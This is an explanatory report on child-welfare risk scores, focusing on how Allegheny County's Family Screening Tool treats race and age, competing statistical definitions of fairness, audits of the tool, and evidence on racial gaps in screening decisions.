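# Race and Age in Child-Welfare Risk Scores, and How People Judge Their Use

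## How child-welfare risk scores work and what fairness can mean for them

A child-welfare risk score is a number used to rank children or families by the predicted chance of a later event, such as a court removing a child from home. A computer program calculates the score from records that public bodies already hold. Some child-welfare agencies, the public bodies that look into suspected abuse and neglect, use these scores to help decide which reports to investigate or which cases to review.

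Race and age raise different concerns for these scores. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites earlier estimates that Black children in the United States are 88% more likely than white children to face an investigation before they turn 18. A score fitted to past decisions may reproduce that gap. Age, at least at first sight, raises the opposite concern, that a score would lose clearly relevant information by ignoring it, since babies die of maltreatment far more often than teenagers do. How far either concern is justified depends on what the score predicts and which definition of fairness one applies.

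### From the phone call to the decision

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh calls a hotline about a seven-year-old boy who keeps coming to school hungry and unwashed. The call is a referral, a report to a child-welfare agency that a child may be abused or neglected. American agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a critical blog post on the federal report of the same name.

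Agency staff then either screen the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. In some states, a screened-in family at low or moderate risk instead gets a milder "alternative response", which looks at what the family needs and makes no finding about maltreatment. Common reasons for screening out are that the call does not concern abuse or neglect, that it contains too little information to act on, or that another agency is better placed to respond (Children's Bureau, *Child Maltreatment 2023*, 2025). Staff screened in 47.1% of referrals in 2024, down from 57.6% in 2017.

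Pennsylvania adds a step before this, in which state staff sort each referral by type. If a referral alleges abuse as defined by state law, the county must investigate, whatever the score. The teacher's call is about neglect, so it goes to a call screener in Allegheny County, the county around Pittsburgh, who decides whether the county should investigate. Until August 2016, screeners relied on professional judgment alone. The county's data system held each family's history with the agency, the courts and the jail, but as Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it, screeners had little guidance on how to use that history, and the county could not check whether they had looked at it. Screeners also never learned what happened to the families they had sent on or turned away, which made it harder for them to improve.

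Since then the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20 for every child in the household and displays only the highest. If that score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the referral goes to investigation unless a supervisor approves screening it out. If the score is below 11 and no child in the household is under 12, the screener sees a recommendation to screen the referral out, but can ignore it without anyone's approval. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and decides.

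The score plays no further part after that, and the investigator does not see it. The investigator visits the boy's home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical records, and must finish within 60 days. The agency may then close the matter or open a case. An open case can mean monitoring by a social worker, services that the family may or must accept, or, often as a last resort, a court order removing the child. Among 79,725 neglect referrals that the county received between 2010 and 2019, staff screened in 44.4%, and in 5.4% at least one child was removed from home within three months. The score can affect removals only indirectly, by changing which families the agency investigates.

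### What the score predicts

Every such score has inputs, a target outcome and, usually, a threshold. The inputs are the recorded facts used in the calculation. In Allegheny County they cover everyone named on the referral, including parents and alleged perpetrators, and come from past referrals, courts, jail, other county services and birth records. The target outcome is the recorded event the score is built to predict. The county chose court-ordered removal from home within two years if staff screen the referral in. Developers take old referrals whose outcomes they know and fit a formula that would have predicted those outcomes well. The formula is often simple. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 publications on algorithms in American child welfare, of which 28 used generalized linear models, which essentially multiply each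 input by a weight and add up the results. The outcome was the risk of a future maltreatment event in 28 of the 50 publications, and most of the others dealt with where to place children already in care.

A family gets a flag if its score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more families in which the target outcome would occur, but also more in which it would not. Data alone cannot determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

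The target outcome is a removal. It has to be a recorded event of this kind because abuse and neglect happen mostly in private, and nobody has a record of the maltreatment itself. An agency's records show what somebody chose to report and what officials then decided, so they can miss maltreatment that happened or indicate maltreatment that didn't. Child Welfare Monitor lists some of the reasons: many cases go unreported, the youngest children cannot describe what happened to them, and adults and children do not always tell the truth. The blog also cites research in which a hotline report alone predicted later reports and children's later development almost as well as a report that investigators had confirmed. If that is right, official confirmation adds surprisingly little information.

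Using removal as the outcome has a similar problem. Removal requires decisions by a caseworker and a judge, and if they treat two groups of families differently, that difference becomes part of the outcome used to set the formula's weights. A removal may also not happen because the investigation led to services that worked. And if staff screen out a family, nobody learns what an investigation would have led to. So Rittenhouse and colleagues measure errors in screening decisions against later removals. In this literature, a "false positive" is a family that was flagged or investigated and kept its children, whether or not the children were safe.

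A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or age, on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another variable. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual example of a zip code that strongly predicts a person's race. School grade would similarly be a proxy for age. Proxies are hard to avoid in child welfare because a variable can both predict the target outcome and reveal the protected attribute, so deleting it loses both kinds of information.

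### National figures by age and race

The US government publishes yearly counts of maltreatment that states have confirmed. The 2024 rates below come from two pages of the Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), *Reduce nonfatal child abuse and neglect* and *Reduce child abuse and neglect deaths*. The rows for race leave out Hispanic children, who have their own row.

| Children | Nonfatal victims per 1,000 | Deaths per 100,000 |
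|---|---|---|
| All | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Aged 0–4 | 10.7 | 7.7 |
| Aged 5–11 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Aged 12–17 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Black | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| White | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 11.0 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Asian | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Infants are at especially high risk, even compared with other young children. NCJTC's *National Child Abuse Prevention Month* (2026), a fact sheet from a training centre for police and child-protection staff, reports 20.1 victims per 1,000 children under one. OCYF's *April 2026 Trauma Tip Sheet* (2026), from Pennsylvania's child-welfare office, reports that 659 of the 1,480 deaths in the 2024 federal data (44.5%) were of children in their first year.

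The rate of nonfatal maltreatment is roughly twice as high for the youngest age group as for the oldest, and roughly twice as high for Black children as for white children. The gaps in deaths are larger, especially by age. Black children die of recorded maltreatment at about three and a half times the white rate, and children under five at about thirteen times the rate of those aged 12 to 17. The age gap in deaths is a large part of the case for letting a score use age, but it gives less support than it appears to, because scores like Allegheny County's predict removals, and deaths are far too rare to have much effect on a formula of that kind.

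The victim counts include a child only when a state records a finding, normally that an allegation was "substantiated" or "indicated", according to ODPHP's notes on method. States set their own definitions and standards of proof, so Maine can report 15.4 victims per 1,000 children while New Jersey reports 1.2. Child Welfare Monitor reasonably refuses to believe that this difference reflects how parents behave. New York recently raised the standard of evidence for its investigators from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance", and Texas narrowed its definition of neglect. Such changes can lower the count without making any child safer. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor and Saito, 2026) notes that over the long run, reports to agencies have risen while confirmed cases have fallen.

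Someone has to rule that maltreatment caused a death, so death counts also depend on judgment, though they seem more reliable because a child's death is hard to overlook. The recorded total fell from 1,979 in 2023 to 1,773 in 2024. Child Welfare Monitor reports that the combined decline in five states was larger than the national drop, and that all five have acknowledged that their declines came from changes or errors in counting. Miscounting on this scale is very unlikely to explain the age pattern, which is steep and steady from year to year, but small changes in the totals are much less reliable.

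The figures show that states confirm maltreatment of Black children about twice as often as of white children. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from differences in maltreatment and how much from who gets reported and how officials decide, and the figures can't separate these causes. They are also rates per child in the population, whereas a screening score is used only for children who have already been reported, and the gap among those children may be larger or smaller. In 2024, Pennsylvania received 176,496 reports of the less serious type, mostly neglect, and 41,070 of the more serious type. Only the more serious type enters the national data, so the federal victim counts omit the referrals that Allegheny County's score helps to sort.

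### Five definitions of fairness

In the definitions, G is a family's group (A or B), X is the inputs, and S is the score. F is 1 if the family is flagged and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the target outcome would occur and 0 if not. P(F = 1 | G = A) is the probability that a family in group A is flagged, where the upright bar means "given that".

Unawareness is the rule that a score must not use the protected attribute as an input. In symbols,

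S = f(X), where X does not contain G.

One fairness rule requires that two families with otherwise identical inputs get identical scores, whatever their race or the age of their children. This rule is the easiest to state and check, but also the easiest to satisfy without changing anything, because the remaining inputs may include proxies for race or age. Cheng and colleagues note that critics have long raised this objection.

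Statistical parity concerns results. The same share of each group should get a flag:

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B).

The parity formula does not include Y, so an agency can test for parity without trusting any record of removals or findings. This is an advantage if the agency suspects that those records are biased. But leaving out Y is also the rule's main weakness, because an agency could choose families carefully in one group and at random in the other and still comply, as long as it chose the same share of each group.

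Equalized odds brings the outcome in. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = B).

For families, this means that a parent whose child would not be removed is equally likely to be flagged needlessly in either group, and a child who would be removed is equally likely to be missed. Rittenhouse and colleagues use a closely related concept, unwarranted disparity, which is a difference in how an agency treats children from two groups who have the same potential for future maltreatment. That potential is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it.

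Calibration starts from the score and asks what it means. A given score should carry the same chance of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s.

If scores are calibrated, a screener can read an 18 the same way whichever group the family belongs to. Without calibration, an 18 would indicate a higher risk for one group than for the other, and a conscientious screener would start privately adjusting for race. Where staff see only a flag, the equivalent requirement is that a flag, or the absence of one, should indicate the same risk in both groups.

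All of these except unawareness compare averages across groups, and averages promise nothing to any particular family. Individual fairness is the rule that similar cases should get similar treatment. If f(x) is the probability that a family with characteristics x gets a flag, and d(x, x′) measures how different two families are, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

The treatment of two families may differ by no more than the families do. Everything now hangs on d, and mathematics does not supply it. In the software that Cheng and colleagues built for their interviews, users could set it themselves, by giving each characteristic a weight w in the formula

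d(p, q) = √( Σ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² ).

Choosing the weights in a risk score is a moral judgment. Someone who sets the weight on race to zero judges that race never makes two families different, and someone who puts a heavy weight on the child's age judges that a baby and a teenager in the same circumstances are different cases. People who agree that like cases should be treated alike may still choose quite different weights.

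### Why a score cannot satisfy them all

Suppose two groups have 1,000 referrals each. The base rate, the share of referrals in which the predicted outcome would occur, is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the "high-risk" referrals, where the outcome would occur, and wrongly flags 20% of the "low-risk" ones, where it would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
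| High-risk referrals | 100 | 200 |
| Low-risk referrals | 900 | 800 |
| High-risk, flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Low-risk, flagged | 180 | 160 |
| All flags | 240 | 280 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 43% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, because the two groups have the same error rates by construction. Statistical parity fails, because 24% of group A is flagged and 28% of group B. The same result also indicates a different level of risk in each group. Among flagged families, 25% in A and about 43% in B are high-risk. Among unflagged families, 5% in A and 11% in B are high-risk.

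The agency could reach parity by flagging 40 more families in group A. If it drew them at random from the 760 unflagged families there, about two would be high-risk, and about 38 others would face an investigation only to make the percentages match. Alternatively, if it had the information to do so, the agency could make flags equally reliable in both groups by cutting the wrongful flags in A from 180 to 80 while still finding the same 60 high-risk cases. Low-risk families would then have a 9% chance of being flagged in A and a 20% chance in B, which breaks equalized odds.

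The trouble is general, and a little algebra is enough to see why. Write p for the base rate, T for the share of high-risk cases that the score flags and W for the share of low-risk cases that it wrongly flags. The share of a group that gets a flag is pT + (1 − p)W. If T and W are the same in both groups, the two shares differ by

(p_B − p_A) × (T − W),

which in the example is 0.1 × 0.4, or 40 families in a thousand. With unequal base rates this is zero only when T equals W, and a score like that flags high-risk and low-risk families at the same rate and is useless.

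For the meaning of a flag, work with odds. The odds that a flag is correct are

p / (1 − p) × T / W.

The odds that a flagged family is high-risk are 1/9 × 3, or one to three, in group A and 1/4 × 3, or three to four, in group B. Equalized odds makes the last factor the same in both groups, so different base rates produce different odds unless W is zero, meaning that the score never flags a low-risk family. If the absence of a flag must also mean the same thing in both groups, the score must then flag every high-risk family. Parity and calibration also conflict when base rates differ. If equal shares of both groups were flagged, and a flag and its absence each meant the same thing in both, the base rates would have to be equal.

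When base rates differ, no useful flag can satisfy any two of statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration, except that a flag that never errs can satisfy equalized odds and calibration. Cheng and colleagues mention this conflict in their review of the field. Better engineering can reduce the errors and some of the conflict, but no agency has a score that never errs, so each agency has to choose among these criteria or leave the choice to whoever wrote the software.

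The base rates in this argument are rates of recorded removals, which can differ from the true rates of high risk. Suppose that 50 of group B's 200 removals would take place only because courts judge B families more harshly, and that the score flags those 50 at the usual 60%. Group B then really has 150 high-risk families and 850 low-risk ones, and the score flags 190 of the 850. The real false positive rate is therefore 22%, rather than the 20% calculated from the records, and only 32% of the flags in B are correct. An audit for equalized odds would miss this because it relies on the records. Statistical parity and unawareness do not depend on the records in this way, which is perhaps their main advantage.

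### What a flag does to a family

The formulas also don't establish whether being flagged is good or bad for a family. A screened-in family faces a visit from a caseworker, questions to the children's teachers, and possibly a court case, but it may also get help. According to the Children's Bureau, 56.0% of the children whom states found to be victims in 2023 received services afterwards, compared with only 19.9% of the other children in investigations or alternative responses. These services are not always help a family would want, because they include foster care, and 40,076 of the children who entered foster care had no finding of maltreatment.

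In the earlier example, group A had 240 flags and group B had 280. Group B has grounds for complaint about the 40 extra flags if a flag is a burden, but group A does if a flag is the way to get help. People therefore have to decide whether a flag helps or burdens a family before they can say which group is wronged by a score, and the agencies that use these scores have not all given the same answer.

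## Allegheny County: how its screening tool handles race and age

In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that flagging a family mostly helps, and describes what follows a high score as protective rather than punitive. Much of its defence of how the tool treats race depends on that view. The tool's use of age has drawn far less attention, although age affects scores more than race does.

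### Three versions

A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the first version from 76,964 records, each covering one child on one referral between April 2010 and April 2014. The team's 2017 methodology report is the first part of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The developers began with more than 800 variables and kept the 112 that passed a test of statistical strength in repeated random samples. They called their cut-off for the test "rather arbitrary".

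The tool's first version contained two models. One predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years if staff screened the referral in. The other predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if staff screened the referral out. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household.

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe the tool's second version, which replaced the first in December 2018. They dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, partly because a high score could simply reflect a custody dispute with frequent calls about the same issue. The other reason was that Black children are most over-represented at the hotline-call stage, so a model that predicts further calls tends to flag them too often.

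That left court-ordered removal as the only target outcome. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that removal is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. But a judge sees only the families that the agency brings to court, so removal is only partly independent of the agency at best.

The second version added birth records and the allegation as inputs. It dropped public-benefit records and most mental-health fields because agencies had changed how they recorded them. The team also switched to LASSO, a regression method that sets the weights of weaker predictors to zero, and 126 of 451 variables kept a weight. The scores from 1 to 20 were still ranks, each covering a twentieth of past records. A score of 20 means the top 5% for predicted risk, but in the team's tests, about 55% of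 referrals with a child scoring 20 led to a removal within two years.

The first version of the tool labeled referrals with the highest removal scores "mandatory screen-in," but staff investigated only 61% of them. The second version replaced this label with the high-risk protocol, which covered 24% of referrals and required supervisors to justify any override in writing.

The county had moved to a third version of the tool by 2023, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. That version again uses mental-health diagnoses as inputs. The county has also changed the rules attached to the score. In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described a high-risk protocol that kept the earlier score cut-off but applied only to households with a child under 16. It also described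 a low-risk protocol for scores of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven. This protocol is wider than the older low-risk rule, which covered only 4% of referrals.

Allegheny County still uses the tool in 2026. The county Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. This description overstates what the score measures, because the developers fitted it to children's removal from their homes.

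### Race: tested, then left out

After an ethical review and long discussions with local groups, the county decided that race could be an input if it substantively improved accuracy. The developers therefore built the first version both ways. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services packet gives these results:

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, removal model | 0.765 | 0.760 |
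| AUC, repeat-report model | 0.731 | 0.715 |
| Two-year removal rate, "mandatory" group relative to low-risk group | 14.1 times | 12.3 times |
| Share of deaths and near-deaths in "mandatory" group | 49% | 49% |
| Black share of "mandatory" group | 56% | 51% |
| Black share of low-risk group | 15% | 19% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen child who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scoring would give 1. The half-point difference in the removal model is well within the margin of error of more than a full point either way.

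The developers described the choice of whether to include race as a trade-off between concern about racial bias and some loss of precision. They recommended leaving race out because the versions with and without it identified the same share of deaths and near-deaths. Two years later, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave the public a simpler reason, that including race does not improve accuracy.

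So the tool follows unawareness, but only because of how a test turned out. A county committed to that rule on principle would not have needed the test, and under its own standard this county would have included race if it had been more predictive. Accuracy here also means accuracy in predicting removals, so if courts remove Black children too readily, including race could raise the score's measured accuracy by helping it predict those removals.

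Black children made up 37% of the sample, and the "mandatory" group made up 24% of referrals. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that the version without race put about 33% of Black referrals and about 19% of the others in the "mandatory" group. With race as an input and a group of the same size, the figures would have been about 36% and 17%. Leaving race out therefore closed roughly a quarter of the gap between Black and other referrals, and the remaining inputs account for the rest.

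County officials say that criminal-justice history, one of the tool's predictors, correlates with race, possibly because of institutional bias, and that racial gaps therefore need continued monitoring. Through the end of 2017, 47% of Black children got a score of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. The first version's repeat-report model also used a race variable, the number of people on a referral whose race was "Unknown". That variable was dropped along with the model, and the developers' list of inputs for the second version contains no race variable.

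### Age: used throughout, never tested in this way

Neither methodology report compares a model with age to a model without it. The developers treated the age variables like any others and kept the ones that helped predict the outcome.

Many of the tool's inputs are based on age. For the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues list separate indicators for a child under one, aged one or two, six to eight, nine to 12, and 13 to 17. The tool also uses adults' ages, with inputs for parents in their teens, in their early twenties, from 45 to 54, and over 65, for alleged perpetrators over 55, and for how old the mother and father were when the child was born. The county supplies the weights only on request, so a reader cannot tell from the published lists how strongly each age input affects the score or in which direction, including whether a baby scores higher than a teenager in the same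 circumstances.

The usual reason for using a child's age is that babies are fragile and cannot ask for help. That reason doesn't apply to a 22-year-old mother. Her age helps the formula predict risk because young parents in past records lost their children at a different rate from other parents. This is the kind of group generalisation that makes people uneasy about using race. She can't control her age any more than her race, although her age changes over time. The county may have a good answer to this objection, but its methodology reports don't include one.

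Age also matters outside the formula. Under the rules described in 2024, if a household scores 9 and its only child is eight, the default is to screen the referral out. If the only child is five, there is no default and the screener decides. A household that scores 19 gets no high-risk notice if its only children are 16 and 17. Under individual fairness, the county would have to defend these differences in treatment.

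The county does have a reason for this second role. Before it adopted the tool, staff could not close a neglect referral involving a child of six or under without a "field screen", a check on the child's safety that comes before any decision to investigate. The rule existed because the vast majority of deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment occur in that age group. When the tool launched, the county lowered the age limit to three and added some other triggers. Evaluators later found that four- to six-year-olds whose referrals staff had screened out became slightly more likely to be reported again, which suggests that the old rule had been useful.

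### The ethical review's argument on race

*Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), the review that the county commissioned before launch, concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate and that *not* using the most accurate measure of risk would raise significant ethical issues. Dare and Gambrill acknowledge that Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child-welfare system and, once reported, were more likely to be investigated and removed from their homes. Using a tool that reproduces these gaps may be acceptable if they reflect greater need but wrong if they reflect bias. The developers' research seemed to show that poverty alone could not explain the gaps.

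Dare and Gambrill then compare the tool with predictive policing. Police stop young Black men more often, so they find more offences among them and make more arrests, and a model fitted to those arrests leads to more stops. Dare and Gambrill accept this objection to policing tools but think it doesn't apply to the county's tool. A high score leads to an investigation, which is supposed to establish how much danger the child is in and reduce it. The investigation could therefore correct the error in a biased score.

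This argument does not fully support its conclusion. The developers wrote that investigations have "some potentially deleterious effects on families", and help is less common than the argument implies. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that, under the tool's first version, it opened a case after about 39% of the investigations that followed neglect-type referrals. About 9% of those investigations led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. The roughly six in ten families without an opened case received little beyond the investigation.

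The contrast with policing is also weaker than it looks. Like a police stop, an investigation gives officials a chance to find something. Some of what they find leads to removals, which become data for the next version of the tool. The investigation corrects a biased score only if investigators and judges are less biased than the people who call the hotline. Investigators never see the score, so they cannot defer to it, but this safeguard does not reduce any bias of their own.

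Dare and Gambrill are more convincing when they argue that the tool should be compared with the screeners rather than with an ideal, because screeners were already making these decisions from the same records and nobody was measuring their errors. This is a good argument for having some tool, but it gives little guidance on which variables to include. They add that it is hard to conceive of an ethical argument against the most accurate instrument. The county evidently accepted such an argument, because it chose the version without race even though the version with race predicted removals slightly better.

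The review cites the developers' finding that screeners were more likely to screen out Black children than white children when the child was under seven and staff had to do a field screen. When the child was older and a field screen was not required, they were more likely to screen in Black children. If the information from field screens explains this difference, the age rule was reducing a racial gap. The county narrowed that rule on the day it introduced the tool. Officials noted the finding in their response and expanded optional field screens for children of any age. The evidence is only suggestive, because referrals about toddlers and teenagers differ in many other ways.

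The county calls the review independent, but the developers' own report lists Dare and Gambrill as members of the consortium that won the contract in 2014. A blogger at NCCPR, an advocacy group, reasonably calls "independent" a stretch. Their membership doesn't refute their arguments, but it is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits and give the endorsement little weight.

### The developers' own checks by race

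In 2018 the developers reported two problems with their first version. The AUC they had reported was too high because some siblings were split between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. The corrected figure was 0.70. They also found that the scores were miscalibrated by race, in the opposite direction from the one critics of the tool might expect. Non-Black children's scores were too high relative to Black children's, so among children with the same score, Black children were more likely to be removed.

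Vaithianathan and colleagues found the same pattern in the second version. The score may underestimate the danger to Black children, or it may estimate the danger correctly while courts remove Black children more readily. In the second case, recalibrating the score would add the courts' bias to it. The removal records cannot show which explanation is right.

The team argued that the flag was nevertheless fair enough for the county's purposes. Flagged Black children were 3.10 times as likely to be removed as unflagged Black children, and for non-Black children the ratio was 3.20. But similar ratios do not establish calibration. If 30% of flagged children and 10% of unflagged children were removed in one group, and 15% and 5% in the other, both ratios would be 3, but flagged children in the first group would be twice as likely to be removed as flagged children in the second.

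Other checks suggest that the score is less informative about Black children. Its AUC was 0.744 for them and 0.774 for non-Black children. The team also linked the scores to hospital records, which tests them against an outcome that child-welfare staff did not decide. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were higher for high-risk children than for others in the same racial group, by a factor of 1.89 among non-Black children and 1.41 among Black children. For injuries classed as abusive, the factors were 1.60 and 1.23.

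The developers included cancer in this test as a placebo, because a score that tracks abuse should not predict it. They reported no strong correlation, which is true for all children together. Among non-Black children, however, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, which was statistically significant and larger than the odds ratio for abusive injury. Part of the score's apparent success with non-Black children may therefore reflect something other than maltreatment, such as how often families use that hospital.

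### The 2023 audit

The ACLU audit used anonymised county data on referrals from 2010 to 2014, which were very similar to the data used for the tool's second version, and the weights of the model running in July 2021. The auditors argue that choices that look technical are really policy choices. They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication, so the county's side has to come from what it wrote before and since.

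The tool gives each household the highest score among its children. When each child keeps an individual score instead, similar shares of Black and non-Black children fall into each of the 20 bands, except the lowest and the highest. Using the household maximum raises everybody's scores, but it raises Black households' scores more than others'.

Some of the rise is arithmetic. Scores of 18 to 20 are three of the twenty bands, so if each child had an equal chance of landing in any band, an only child would put the household over the threshold 15% of the time. With three children, the chance would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, if their scores were unrelated. Siblings share parents and much of their history, so the real increase is smaller. Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so household size does not explain the racial gap.

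The auditors give the example of a family with children aged five, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The call is about the five-year-old, but the screener sees only a high-risk notice, triggered entirely by the 15-year-old's score.

The county explains that staff had to assess every child on a referral long before the tool existed, and that labelling one of them the victim is somewhat arbitrary. This justifies scoring all the children but not hiding all the scores except one, since the county could just as easily show every child's score. In 2024 officials said they might display several scores, but for different outcomes rather than different children.

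The auditors also looked at which households had certain records. Like the county, they counted a household as Black if at least one person on the referral was recorded as Black.

| Share of households | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| In the high-risk protocol | 33% | 20% |
| Someone ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone ever eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

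When the auditors retrained the model without any juvenile-probation data, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, and the share of households with a probation record that it labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. The county says every factor in the model has significant predictive power, but a variable may predict well by itself yet add almost nothing to a model with a hundred others. If that is the case here, accuracy is a poor reason to keep a variable that applies three times as often to Black households. However, AUC summarises the ranking of all children, so a tiny change in it doesn't show how many children who would later be removed from home have dropped below the threshold for a flag.

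The auditors also objected that an "ever in jail" variable applies for life, whatever the charge and whether or not it led to a conviction. Families can hardly contest a score on these grounds because, as the Associated Press reported, neither they nor their lawyers may see it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had already answered a version of this complaint in 2019. It said that scores change as the data change, that the county erases unfounded hotline reports after a year and 120 days, and that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. These are fair replies about hotline reports and benefits, but they don't address old jail bookings.

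Removing all the "ever in" variables, the most objectionable proxies, narrows the racial gap only slightly. On referrals naming five or more people, the model recommended investigation for 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without those variables, the gap was 15.6 points. Removing them also barely reduced accuracy, with the AUC again falling only to 0.737.

Disability raised a similar concern. A person's score could be up to three points higher if the alleged perpetrator had any record of using the county's mental-health or addiction services, even when every other input was the same. In 2023, news outlets reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool over possible discrimination against people with disabilities. The county had said earlier that using a service does not in itself raise a score, and that the effect depends on who used the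 service, what kind it was and how recently they used it.

In their April 2024 paper, officials argue more generally that critics should look at what screeners do with the score. They cite evaluations in which the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates narrowed after the county began using the tool. They have not answered the audit point by point.

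## Racial gaps before and after workers saw a score

In the evaluations that Allegheny County officials cite, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates narrowed after the county began using the tool. This is an improvement if screeners had been quicker to investigate Black families than equally risky white ones. But if they had investigated more Black families because more Black children were in danger, they may now be missing some of those children.

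### Different risk or biased decisions

There is evidence for both explanations. Brett Drake and colleagues (2011) make the case for risk by comparing the racial gap in confirmed maltreatment with racial gaps in infant deaths, low birth weight and premature birth, which caseworkers don't decide. If biased caseworkers were inflating the figures for Black families, the gap in confirmed maltreatment should be larger than the others. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who summarise this literature, report that the gaps are broadly similar, which suggests that the same hardships explain all of them. Poverty is the obvious candidate. In 2021, Drake and colleagues reviewed the evidence linking it to maltreatment, and recent studies suggest that the link is causal. In several studies, racial gaps in referrals, confirmed cases and foster care shrank once researchers took income into account, and some reversed.

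This is decent evidence about average risk but weak evidence about how officials decide. Premature birth has many causes unrelated to how parents treat their children, so its racial gap is at best a rough guide to how large a gap in maltreatment to expect. Even if two groups differ in average risk, officials can still treat equally risky families from each group differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse of Black children and more likely to overlook abuse of white children.

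Jason Baron and colleagues (2026) study the decisions more directly, using data from Michigan. They estimate unwarranted disparity, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Let D be 1 if a screener sends a referral for investigation and 0 if not. Let M be 1 if the child would later suffer maltreatment if the agency did not step in, and 0 if not. They aim to compare P(D = 1 | M = 1) for Black and white children, do the same for M = 0, and average the two differences.

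The difficulty is that records contain M only for children whom the agency left alone. A little algebra helps:

P(D = 1 | M = 1) = 1 − P(D = 0 and M = 1) / P(M = 1).

Researchers can count the numerator, which is the share of all referrals that staff screened out and that later went badly. The denominator, the share of all children with M = 1, is unknown. But if calls reach screeners more or less at random, every screener gets a similar mix of families, and a screener who turns nearly everybody away leaves nearly the whole mix at home. Researchers can then estimate P(M = 1) from what happens to those families, separately for each race.

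Baron and colleagues found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of this disparity and later decisions for the rest, which limits how much any screening tool can reduce it. In further work, the same group found similar patterns across the United States.

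This method also depends on a recorded event, because M indicates whether a child had a new investigation within six months. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, some Black children who were safe will count as maltreated. Comparing them with white children who were in danger would probably make the estimated disparity too small.

The two findings are compatible. Black children can face more danger on average, largely because of poverty, and also more intervention at any given level of danger. The evidence supports both claims, but neither method can measure how much of the national gap each explains.

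### Allegheny County before and after the tool

In July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues published the most detailed evaluation of the Allegheny tool. Two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. They built the tool under contract, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a company that sells data-analytics consulting. They disclose all this, and the study appeared in an academic journal, but its weak points deserve a close look.

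The researchers compared neglect referrals that included a Black child with referrals that included a white child and no Black child. About half of the referrals included a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of residents are Black. The estimated effect of the tool is a difference between two differences:

(Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before).

Before staff had the tool, they screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The gap then fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. The screen-in rate dropped by about four points for Black referrals and barely changed for white referrals.

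Part of the original gap arose because referrals involving Black children tended to include more children and more young ones. After adjusting for the children's ages and number, the allegation and the type of caller, the researchers put the earlier gap at 8.5 points. When they also compared only referrals with the same risk score, which they calculated retroactively for older referrals, the earlier gap was 6.4 points, and it fell by 3.1 points, or 48%, after workers began seeing scores. By adjusting for age, the researchers made a judgment about fairness, since they treated a child's age as a legitimate reason for different treatment and looked for racial differences only among referrals with children of similar ages.

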